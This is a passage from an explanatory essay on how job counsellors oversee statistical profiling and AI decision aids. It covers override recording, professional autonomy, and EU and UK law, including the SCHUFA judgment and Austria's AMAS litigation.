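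Mou and colleagues' system observes the expert's accuracy only on cases deferred to the expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models backed by a limited number of human reviewers. In that setting, the missing information is about the model's accuracy, because an answer sent without review provides no evidence of whether it was correct. Estonia's pilot without mandatory counselling for low-risk job seekers could create the same gap. According to the OECD, the pilot is meant to free counsellors for those who need them most, but it sorts people by predicted risk, not by whether a counsellor would judge their case better. Keeping the meeting for a randomly chosen few per cent of the low-risk group would preserve some feedback.

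Deferral can also change how well people judge. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, only about 3% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the methods deferred roughly 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred. Participants who saw far more of one type were less accurate on that type than those who saw a balanced mix. They had probably expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves when the same answer kept coming up. Classifying galaxies is very different from counselling, but the result undermines the deferral rule's assumption that experts will be as accurate on the cases they receive as on the cases used for training.

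These methods mostly concern questions with one right answer. A rule tested in *B-Learner* (2023) is closer to what agencies need for choosing a programme. The system estimates a range for the effect of a treatment, allowing for unrecorded facts that may have influenced past decisions. It makes a recommendation only if the range excludes zero, and otherwise leaves the decision to the expert. For example, if the system estimates that coaching would raise a client's chance of work by 2 to 14 percentage points, it recommends coaching. If the range runs from −3 to 12, it makes no recommendation and the counsellor decides. The test used simulated outcomes, but agencies could adopt the rule without any data on how accurate their counsellors are.

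### Has any agency completed the cycle?

In 2019, Desiere and colleagues recommended that employment services keep updating their profiling systems with feedback from everyone involved, and predicted that this would improve accuracy and trust. To test this, an agency would have to record disagreements, change the model in response and measure the result on new clients. No employment service appears to have published an account of all three steps. Some may have taken them without publishing the results, as Junquera and Kern (2024) note that detailed documentation of profiling methods is often not public.

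Some accounts describe parts of the cycle. Austria's AMS added the perspective check after its pilot, but this changed the procedure rather than the model, and the ban came before anyone could measure the effect. Sweden introduced a new model in 2023 with higher reported accuracy, but the higher figure does not show that overrides contributed to the improvement. Interreg Europe's *StAP (Statistically Assisted Profiling)* describes a system used in all of an employment service's offices since 2018. The service measures success by surveying its counsellors, 90% of whom found the profiling useful, but counsellors might also say this of a system whose errors they had not noticed.

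An agency could start with a small problem, such as the overrides for ineligible clients in Sweden. It could add an eligibility check in randomly chosen offices and leave the others unchanged. If overrides for ineligibility fell in the offices with the check and nothing else got worse, the agency would have documented a full cycle, from counsellors' overrides to a tested rule. It could then try the same with a new variable in the model.

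## What does professional autonomy require, and can recording disagreements weaken it?

To learn from overrides, an agency has to record them and some of the reasons for them. Managers can use the same records to check up on counsellors. Whether this threatens counsellors' autonomy depends on what autonomy means, which scholars of public administration were debating long before employment services adopted statistical profiling.

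### From the front desk to the software

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) noted that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and similar officials all deal directly with the public and have wide discretion. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines in effect become public policy, because what people get from the government is what these officials do.

Lipsky argued that large caseloads and small budgets stop officials from treating each person as an individual, so they develop shortcuts that are fair at best and amount to favouritism and stereotyping at worst. Officials who stay in the job tend to lower their expectations of themselves and their clients, and come to see this as realism. He did not regard discretion as simply a privilege, and Chang and Brewer (2022) note that he traced it to these dilemmas rather than to officials' own preferences. On this view, a Greek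 counsellor with 665 clients has plenty of discretion but little chance to use it well.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers were moving discretion away from such officials. At the Dutch student grants office, one of their examples, officials used to estimate the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it. A template for decision letters requires fixed categories of decision, which require a standard assessment, which requires a fixed set of data. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. Under a new law in 1986, staff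 mostly typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis call the end point of this process a system-level bureaucracy. Discretion there belongs to the software designers and legal specialists who turn laws into code and decide, for example, how to define a vague term. The Dutch designers built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court did not accept.

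The argument covers agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed rules. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether it also applies to work such as teaching or nursing. A law in "if–then" form is easy to program, but a law that tells officials to weigh several interests is not. Counselling involves both kinds of decision. A counsellor can mostly rely on if–then rules to decide whether Marta is eligible for a course, but has to weigh several considerations to decide whether it would suit her.

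Research at Germany's employment agency suggests that counsellors keep some discretion even when software structures their work. Dolata, Schenk and colleagues (2020), in *When the System does not Fit*, observed counsellors using case-management software that the agency had built for documentation and control rather than prediction. The screen could embarrass counsellors in front of a client by showing something they could not explain or override. Counsellors bypassed official directives in small ways, such as turning the monitor, and cited reasons such as transparency and respect for the client. Dolata and colleagues conclude that the counsellors actively mediated between client and system, and that the predicted shift to a system-level bureaucracy had not happened.

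### Four meanings of autonomy

For a counsellor who works with an automated system, autonomy can mean at least four things:

- authority over the decision, so that the counsellor can reject a recommendation and the rejection takes effect
- a say in the system's aims, such as which outcome it predicts and where the cut-offs lie
- the time and skill to form an independent judgement
- freedom from being scored against the machine, so that supervisors do not judge counsellors by how closely they or their results match its output

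An agency that promises to leave the final decision to the counsellor promises only authority over that decision. Polish counsellors had this authority but very little other autonomy. They could change a profile, but the ministry controlled the formula, interviews were very short, and the software recorded every change.

Elsewhere, counsellors had more autonomy, but performance assessment could still limit it. Austria's AMS intended to let counsellors move most clients to a different group, but its performance targets counted only the groups the computer assigned. Counsellors in Fribourg made every decision themselves, but they may have thought supervisors would judge them against the predicted duration.

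An individual counsellor can also give up some authority without the profession losing its autonomy. Doctors, for example, often follow treatment guidelines that other doctors have written. Sweden's rule that a committee had to approve certain overrides took a decision away from individual counsellors. The rule would have been easier to reconcile with professional autonomy if counsellors had written it and sat on the committee.

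### What German counsellors thought of an AI assistant

A German pilot shows how counsellors can keep the decision but lose influence over the aim. *Evaluationsbericht zur Einbindung von KI in die Berufsberatung* (Fischer, 2026) evaluates a prototype for careers guidance. The federal employment agency's university developed the prototype with AI researchers and practising counsellors. The software transcribes the conversation, picks out criteria such as the client's interests, and suggests questions to ask and occupations from an official database, but counsellors can ignore all of this.

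One participant nevertheless felt the software had turned the session into a "detective game" to find the right occupation. The client, a simulated young woman with wide-ranging interests, needed to explore further, but the participants found themselves narrowing her options too early. The participant believed counselling should make clients better able to decide and act for themselves, whereas the software was built to match people to occupations. An override button would not have solved this, because the participant did not object to any particular recommendation.

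Most people who saw the prototype were less worried. Of the 97 people who filled in a questionnaire, 82% agreed that the counsellor remains the central figure, and 68% agreed that AI fits their idea of professional counselling. But a third agreed that it intrudes strongly on the counsellor's professionalism. Students were less confident than counsellors and experts that the counsellor would remain central, perhaps because they have most of their careers ahead of them.

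These figures reflect first impressions rather than experience at work. Only 26 of the respondents were practising counsellors, and 59 had merely watched a demonstration. All the clients were simulated, and the university that developed the prototype also collected the data. Focus group participants said that a real consultation sometimes lasts only 20 minutes and that clicking through the menus interrupted the conversation.

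### Do counsellors lose skill?

Authority over a decision is worth less if the counsellor can no longer judge the case without help. In the Dutch agencies, automation removed skilled work. Police officers and prosecutors used to consider the circumstances of each speeding offence, but after 1990 the staff of a central collection agency mostly entered data, checked addresses and handled payments. Employees at the student grants office complained that automation had made their work like a conveyor-belt job. The jobs came to require less skill, but this doesn't show that individual workers became less skilled.

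The German evaluation recorded participants' opinions about skill but did not test it. Some said that they had less to remember with the software and were freer to think creatively. One thought it could break counsellors' old habits, such as suggesting a job in a doctor's surgery to every school-leaver who likes biology. Others insisted that counsellors would still need their own knowledge of occupations to check the output. Students also saw the simulated clients as a chance to practise, so the software might build skills during training but weaken them in daily use.

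An agency could measure this by giving counsellors a few cases each month without the system's output and tracking their accuracy over several years. The independent first judgements that help to find a system's hidden errors would also provide this measure and keep counsellors in practice.

Counsellors' autonomy depends heavily on what their agency does with the time the software saves. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports an eight-month study of four algorithms in daily use at an American child-welfare agency. The researchers found that relying too heavily on algorithms to serve the agency's procedures can damage caseworkers' discretion. Algorithms can support discretion, but only if the agency's procedures, including its resources and training, fully support that use. The researchers also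 note that learning to interpret an algorithm's output is a skill that does not yet count as part of professional expertise.

### Why recording can favour agreement

A written reason for an override can help developers correct the system. It also lets a client who was refused help find out why, and lets a reviewer check whether the reason was sound. Professionals who claim the right to answer for their decisions can hardly object in principle to explaining them.

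The difficulty arises when only disagreement needs an explanation. Suppose a counsellor weighs the benefit she expects from an override, *b*, against the trouble it causes her. If overriding costs her *c*₁ in time and worry, and agreeing costs her *c*₂, she will override only if

*b* > *c*₁ − *c*₂

If agreeing places no burden on the counsellor, she will let a recommendation stand whenever the expected benefit of changing it is smaller than *c*₁, the burden of disagreeing. The agency therefore receives no record of her disagreement when she sees a modest benefit or is unsure of it, and developers may take her silence as confirmation that the system was right.

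Having to give reasons could be useful if the effort discourages weak overrides. The Swedish results provide some evidence for this. Counsellors did not have to give reasons for overrides that put extra people on intensive support, and those were the overrides that appear to have done harm. But they differed from the other overrides in many ways, and the estimates were imprecise. The effort may also discourage the wrong overrides, because a counsellor who is sure of a mistaken hunch will write the explanation, while one with a well-founded doubt may let it go.

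### Recording without penalising dissent

In the formula, only the difference between the effort of disagreeing and the effort of agreeing matters, so an agency could remedy the problem by making disagreement easier or by asking for reasons when counsellors agree as well. The table compares four rules for 100 cases, assuming that counsellors override the system in 10 cases under every rule and that writing a reason takes two minutes.

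| Rule | Reasons for overriding | Reasons for agreeing | Total time | Extra time per override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every override | 10 | 0 | 20 min | 2 min |
| Every override and one agreement in ten | 10 | 9 | 38 min | 1.8 min |
| One case in five, whatever the decision | 2 | 18 | 40 min | None |
| Every case, before the recommendation appears | 10 | 90 | 200 min | None |

If the agency asks counsellors about one agreement in ten, it learns something about why they agree, but this hardly reduces the penalty for disagreeing. Asking about agreements and overrides at the same rate removes the penalty but loses most of the reasons for overrides. A national agency would still have enough to learn from, since Swedish counsellors made almost 18,000 overrides in a year and asking about one in five would yield about 3,600 reasons, but a small office would learn almost nothing.

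If counsellors write their reasons before the recommendation appears, nobody yet knows whether those reasons will count as dissent. However, this takes five times as long as the next slowest rule, and counsellors in Fribourg at first refused to fill in a similar form. An agency could require it only for a random sample of cases.

The agency can also measure how much the usual rule, which requires a reason only for overrides, deters counsellors from disagreeing with the software. In a sample of cases, the software would announce at the start that the counsellor must give a reason whether they agree or override. Suppose counsellors override 14% of these cases and 8% of the others. The difference suggests that the usual rule suppresses many overrides, although part of it may be because people think harder when they know they will have to explain themselves.

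Reducing the typing doesn't help a counsellor who is more worried about who will read the recorded disagreement. To address that worry, the agency has to keep feedback on the system separate from appraisal of the counsellor. The client's file would contain the counsellor's name and reason for disagreeing, so that the client can challenge the decision. Developers would receive the reason without the name, and supervisors would not receive individual override rates. The separation can't be perfect, because colleagues in a small office will often recognise the case or the writing style.

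Managers have a legitimate reason to want to know which counsellors make bad decisions, but the results of individual overrides are a poor way to find out. The Swedish counsellors made an average of about 147 decisions each in 2022 and overrode the system in roughly 20 of them. If half of a counsellor's 20 clients would normally find work, chance alone could move the result by about 22 percentage points in either direction, so a ranking of counsellors based on these results would mostly reflect luck. A better method would be for experienced colleagues to review a random sample of each counsellor's decisions, including those that agreed with the system, without seeing its recommendations. They could also look for patterns across all of a counsellor's decisions, such as less help for clients with foreign surnames.

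Speech recognition software like the German prototype could capture what a counsellor said about a decision without any typing, whether or not the counsellor agreed with the system. That would remove most of the difference in paperwork between agreeing and disagreeing, but the software would also record everything else said in the session. Participants in the German focus groups wanted the agency to delete recordings after each session, partly to protect clients and partly to ease fears that employers would use them for surveillance. Some also liked the idea of an automatic ten-line summary. If the counsellor could correct the summary before saving it, the agency could delete the recording and still have the counsellor's reason.

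Counsellors could gain a say in the system's aims by helping to design it, but only if they take part in the important choices. Practising counsellors helped develop the German prototype, yet it still drew the complaint about a "detective game". Saxena and colleagues found that acceptance of an algorithm depends on whether both caseworkers and management trust the outcome it targets. An agency would therefore need to consult counsellors before it chooses what to predict. They could then argue, for example, that a job lasting two years should count for more than one lasting two months.

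Counsellors should not be the only people consulted, because their interests can differ from those of their clients. One Polish counsellor called it a "big plus" not to have to take care of people in profile III, and so would have had little reason to redesign that profile.

### Unequal treatment and the client's own say

One argument against leaving more to counsellors is that discretion has harmed people. Officials at the Dutch grants office once decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Bovens and Zouridis point out that an automated system cannot see how a student arrives. They also cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully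 supported them. *Digital discretion*, a literature review, suggests that computerised discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

Designers can also write a prejudice into the software's rules. If they had programmed the assumption about sewing, every girl would have received less. But a rule that applies to everyone is easier to detect and correct. A court that rejects the interpretation of travel expenses written into the software can change the outcome for all students, whereas a ruling against one official may leave other officials free to carry on.

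Uniform rules can also prevent justified exceptions. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine, but the later automated system did not allow for this. The argument for uniformity is therefore strongest where the criteria are clear and complete, as with many eligibility rules, and weaker where clients with identical data may have different needs.

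Discretion also gives counsellors power over their clients. Lipsky observed that people who depend on public services can rarely go elsewhere, and that they risk antagonising the official whose help they need if they insist on their rights. A counsellor who controls what clients learn about their prospects has even more power.

HECAT, a European research project, tried to change this by working "with, not on, the unemployed". Its website, MyLabourMarket, let people look up pay and vacancies in different occupations, search for jobs by qualities such as meaningful work, and estimate how long they were likely to remain unemployed. *Report on collected data during pilot including benchmarking* (Hansen, Pultz and Müller, 2023) describes tests at two Slovenian employment offices in September 2022 and March 2023. The researchers held 11 interviews with counsellors and 24 with unemployed people,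 plus a focus group with eight more unemployed people. Participants tried the website with a researcher beside them, and almost nobody used it in real counselling or job searches.

Tuite's summary is that counsellors wanted to control access to the information, but the interviews show more disagreement among them. One counsellor, considering an estimate of 290 days until a client found work, said, "Perhaps I won't show my clients this." Another expected that people who saw an estimate of 30 days would complain if they had no job by then. But some counsellors did not object to clients calculating the estimate at home.

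The unemployed participants were divided too. One said they would take a long estimate as a signal to try another occupation instead of wasting time. Another was glad to see a 90% chance of work within two months but thought a worse result might discourage people. About as many found the estimate irrelevant to their situation as found it meaningful, and many could not understand the graph. Several wanted to compare occupations, and one suggested doing so with a counsellor while making a plan. Hansen and colleagues warn that the results may differ in other countries, partly because Slovenian counsellors may have more discretion than most.

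The counsellors had a point, since a client may well mistake an estimate of 290 days for a date. But that is a reason to explain the number, not necessarily to hide it. Hansen and colleagues recommend showing how the estimate would change if the client aimed for a related occupation, which would make bad news more useful. A counsellor could also ask whether the client wants to see the estimate. If Marta had known about her 40%, she might have asked to keep her place on the coaching course in case the dental practice changed its mind.

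## When does the law treat the decision as the counsellor's own?

If Marta wants to contest the loss of her coaching place, her rights depend partly on who legally counts as the decision-maker. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law permits it and protects the people concerned. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. They can also ask for meaningful information about the system's logic.

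If an agency's counsellors really make the decisions, the agency avoids these extra duties, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. A counsellor's involvement may therefore leave a client with less right to an explanation of the score.

### How a score can itself be a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to rely on a human's final say, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the score to banks, which decide whether to lend. On a narrow reading of the law, the score therefore only prepares the decision.

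The court rejected that reading. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and a German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Calculating the score is therefore already an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. Austria's highest administrative court sets out this reasoning at length (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

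The word "solely" thus applies to how the score is produced, even if a person acts on it later. The relevant fact about that person is how far the score guides what they do.

The court also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it. This reason is weaker for an employment service that both calculates the score and acts on it, because the client can ask one agency about both. The Austrian court applied the SCHUFA test to the employment service anyway.

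### The Austrian case

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS, the system that would have sorted job seekers into three groups, in August 2020. The ban was to take effect on 1 January 2021, when counsellors would have had to start using the system, unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority's main objection was that the law on employment services described the agency's tasks only in general terms and did not mention profiling. It also thought AMAS fell under Article 22. AMS's internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, but the authority considered them non-binding and therefore not open to outside review. It could not rule out that some decisions would rest on the score alone.

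The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and it held that the guidelines did bind AMS staff. The guidelines required counsellors to discuss the computed chances with the client, record any disagreement and then decide. The authority had argued that counsellors with less time for each client might adopt the score by routine. The court replied that this concerned how AMS ensured that its staff used the system properly, which was not the subject of the case.

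The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling on 21 December 2023. It had waited for the SCHUFA judgment, which came two weeks earlier. The court agreed with AMS that existing law allowed the agency to use the data, including health data, to assess people's prospects. But it held that counsellors' final say did not settle the Article 22 question, since the banks in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. Guidelines and training might show that the score would not be the only basis for assigning a client to a group, but they did not rule out that it would be decisive.

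The judges sent the case back for a hearing because the lower court had not established what counsellors would consider besides the score, how much those other factors would count, or how counsellors were supposed to use the score. They did not find that AMAS was illegal.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* quotes its finding that counsellors' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive". The court distinguished the counsellors from the banks in the SCHUFA case because they had real authority and were sometimes obliged to depart from the score. The Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2025), a newsletter for public bodies, lists the judgment beside a Munich ruling on when a credit score counts as an automated decision. Courts in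 both countries still seem to be working out how heavily a decision must rely on a score for the score to count as an automated decision.

### Can written instructions show who decides?

PPC Land reports safeguards from the judgment that are more specific than a promise that the counsellor decides, but each leaves something unresolved for a system that never went into general use.

| Safeguard | What it allows | What remains open |
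|---|---|---|
| A personal interview before every assessment | The counsellor can learn about debts, housing or motivation | Whether the counsellor has already seen the score |
| Changes that the system cannot overwrite | An override takes effect | How often counsellors would make one |
| Explanations of the score, and a contact person in each regional office who can check it | The counsellor can question a doubtful score | Whether there is time to ask |
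| Monitoring of counsellors' changes | Managers can step in if acceptance becomes routine | How few changes would count as routine |
| An ombudsman in each office | Clients can complain | Whether clients would know what to complain about |

AMS's own training slides add to these doubts. They show that counsellors could often see the score before the interview and could not move a client down to the lowest group on their own judgement.

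The court said there were no indications that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. But counsellors had used the system only in tests, so few such indications could exist. Poland's rules also let counsellors change the result, but Polish counsellors rarely did. Austria might well have done better, because AMS planned to watch for routine acceptance of the score, but nobody can say by how much.

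One could measure how strongly counsellors draw on a score by comparing their decisions with and without it. Suppose they would put 250 of 1,000 clients in a different group from the computer without seeing the score, which was the rate of disagreement in Austria's early pilot. If they put only 20 in a different group after seeing it, the score has changed the outcome for roughly 230 people, and counsellors are clearly relying on it heavily. If the number stays close to 250, they are mostly deciding for themselves.

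The authority's position had the same weakness as the court's. The authority banned the system partly because sole reliance on the score "could not be ruled out", but that is true of almost any system before launch. The court's judgment is easier to defend as a finding that a ban in advance went too far than as a finding about what counsellors would have done. A limited launch would have tested both sides' predictions, with permission to continue only if counsellors' first judgements and final decisions showed that they were deciding independently.

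### A victory for a system that no longer exists

AMS had deleted the system before any court ruled on it. The ban covered storing and processing the data as well as using the scores, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the agency had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020. The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, put the value of the lost work at about €2.5 million. When the first court ruling lifted the ban that December, *Automated Decisionmaking*, a notice on the news site netzpolitik.org, reported that AMAS could go nationwide from the spring, although little of the system was left by then.

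Kopf said after the 2025 judgment that AMS would not revive the project, because too much time had passed and one would probably now use AI instead of regression. But Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by an EU agency, describes the ruling as supporting "continued use" of the tool. PPC Land similarly writes that a voluntary pilot continued until the legal position was clear. Kopf's account is more credible, since he runs the agency and had no obvious reason to say falsely that the project was over.

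Austria could also pass a law that permits automated decisions, as Article 22 allows. epicenter.works (2026) objects to a government bill that it says would let authorities issue fully automated decisions. The Austrian Economic Chamber says the bill covers simple, standardised mass procedures, but epicenter.works says the text contains no such limit. The bill would probably affect benefit claims more than counselling, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that AMS's counselling and action plans are services rather than official decisions.

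### What the AI Act asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems even when a counsellor clearly makes the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
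- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties go further than a right to override. Swedish counsellors, who could not see the score behind a recommendation, would have struggled to interpret the output correctly. But Article 14 concerns what people are able to do. It sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors they must catch. An agency could argue that it complies even if its counsellors almost never find a mistake, though "support" in Article 26 might reasonably include enough time to check for mistakes.

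Whether a profiling system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act's employment heading mainly covers recruitment and the management of workers, so it would apply to software that filters job applications but not obviously to a forecast of how long someone will be unemployed. A better fit is the heading for systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, and the Act's preamble mentions protection after loss of employment. An agency might argue, however, that a coaching course is not "essential". If the system determines access to vocational training institutions, the education heading may also apply.

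College systems also have to be judged case by case. The Act lists systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education a person can access. The list less clearly covers software that only prompts an advisor to call a student, but such software would be hard to exclude if colleges used its score to steer students into easier courses. The Act doesn't cover Georgia State's advising software unless someone offers or uses it in the EU.

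An agency cannot avoid the Act's requirements simply by calling the output a second opinion. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people. The agency might instead argue that its model is too simple to count as AI. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI have a passage about mathematical optimisation that mentions logistic regression among the methods that can fall outside the definition. It is debatable whether that passage covers a model like Austria's.

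None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for employment services and colleges, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they were already using.

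### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling was used to reach the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can issue regulations about what qualifies.

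The new law permits most significant automated decisions if people are told about them and can give their view, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. Those limits would apply to a British copy of the Austrian model, because one of its inputs is whether the job seeker has a health impairment.

The British rule depends on what the counsellor contributed, while the SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the score guided the result, so the two could lead to different answers. If a counsellor listens carefully to every client but nearly always settles on the group the system computed, Britain might count the counsellor as meaningfully involved, while the EU could still count the score as an automated decision.

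### Does requiring oversight make bad systems acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human input without defining it. Green objects that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms well, although most research suggests they can't. In London, for example, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

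If the assumption is wrong, requiring oversight can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting the agency and the software company shift the blame to the person at the front desk. Green cites the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, which accepted the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges had discretion over how to use them. The Austrian litigation followed a similar course. Kopf took the 2025 judgment as confirmation that AMS had acted lawfully, but the dispute was about data protection and who would decide, not whether the three groups would have helped job seekers.

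Green wrote that, read literally, rules like Article 22 could be avoided with any nominal human involvement. This part of his criticism applies less since SCHUFA, because nominal involvement is no longer enough, at least if the score largely determines what the human does. But the Austrian outcome suggests that an agency can still meet the stricter test with good documents.

The evidence on human oversight is also more varied than Green's summary implies. The later Colorado trial suggests that people can use a risk score well if they have information the score leaves out and can look up most of the information behind it. This supports requiring those conditions, but not assuming that human oversight will improve every system.

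Another reply is that the counsellor is also there to listen to the client and explain the decision, which matters even if the counsellor's overrides are no more accurate than the system. But this does not address the complaint about blame, because a counsellor who had five minutes and did not see the score should not be held responsible for a bad recommendation as though it were entirely their own.

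Green would keep a human involved, but he proposes that agencies justify each system in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to review and reject it. The AI Act requires part of this. Before first using most listed high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work. They do not have to show that the oversight works or obtain public approval.

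Green's proposal is difficult to apply in practice because an agency can hardly prove that its counsellors oversee a system effectively until they have used it. The agency could gather the evidence in a pilot by recording counsellors' judgements before and after they see the score and following up what happens to the clients.
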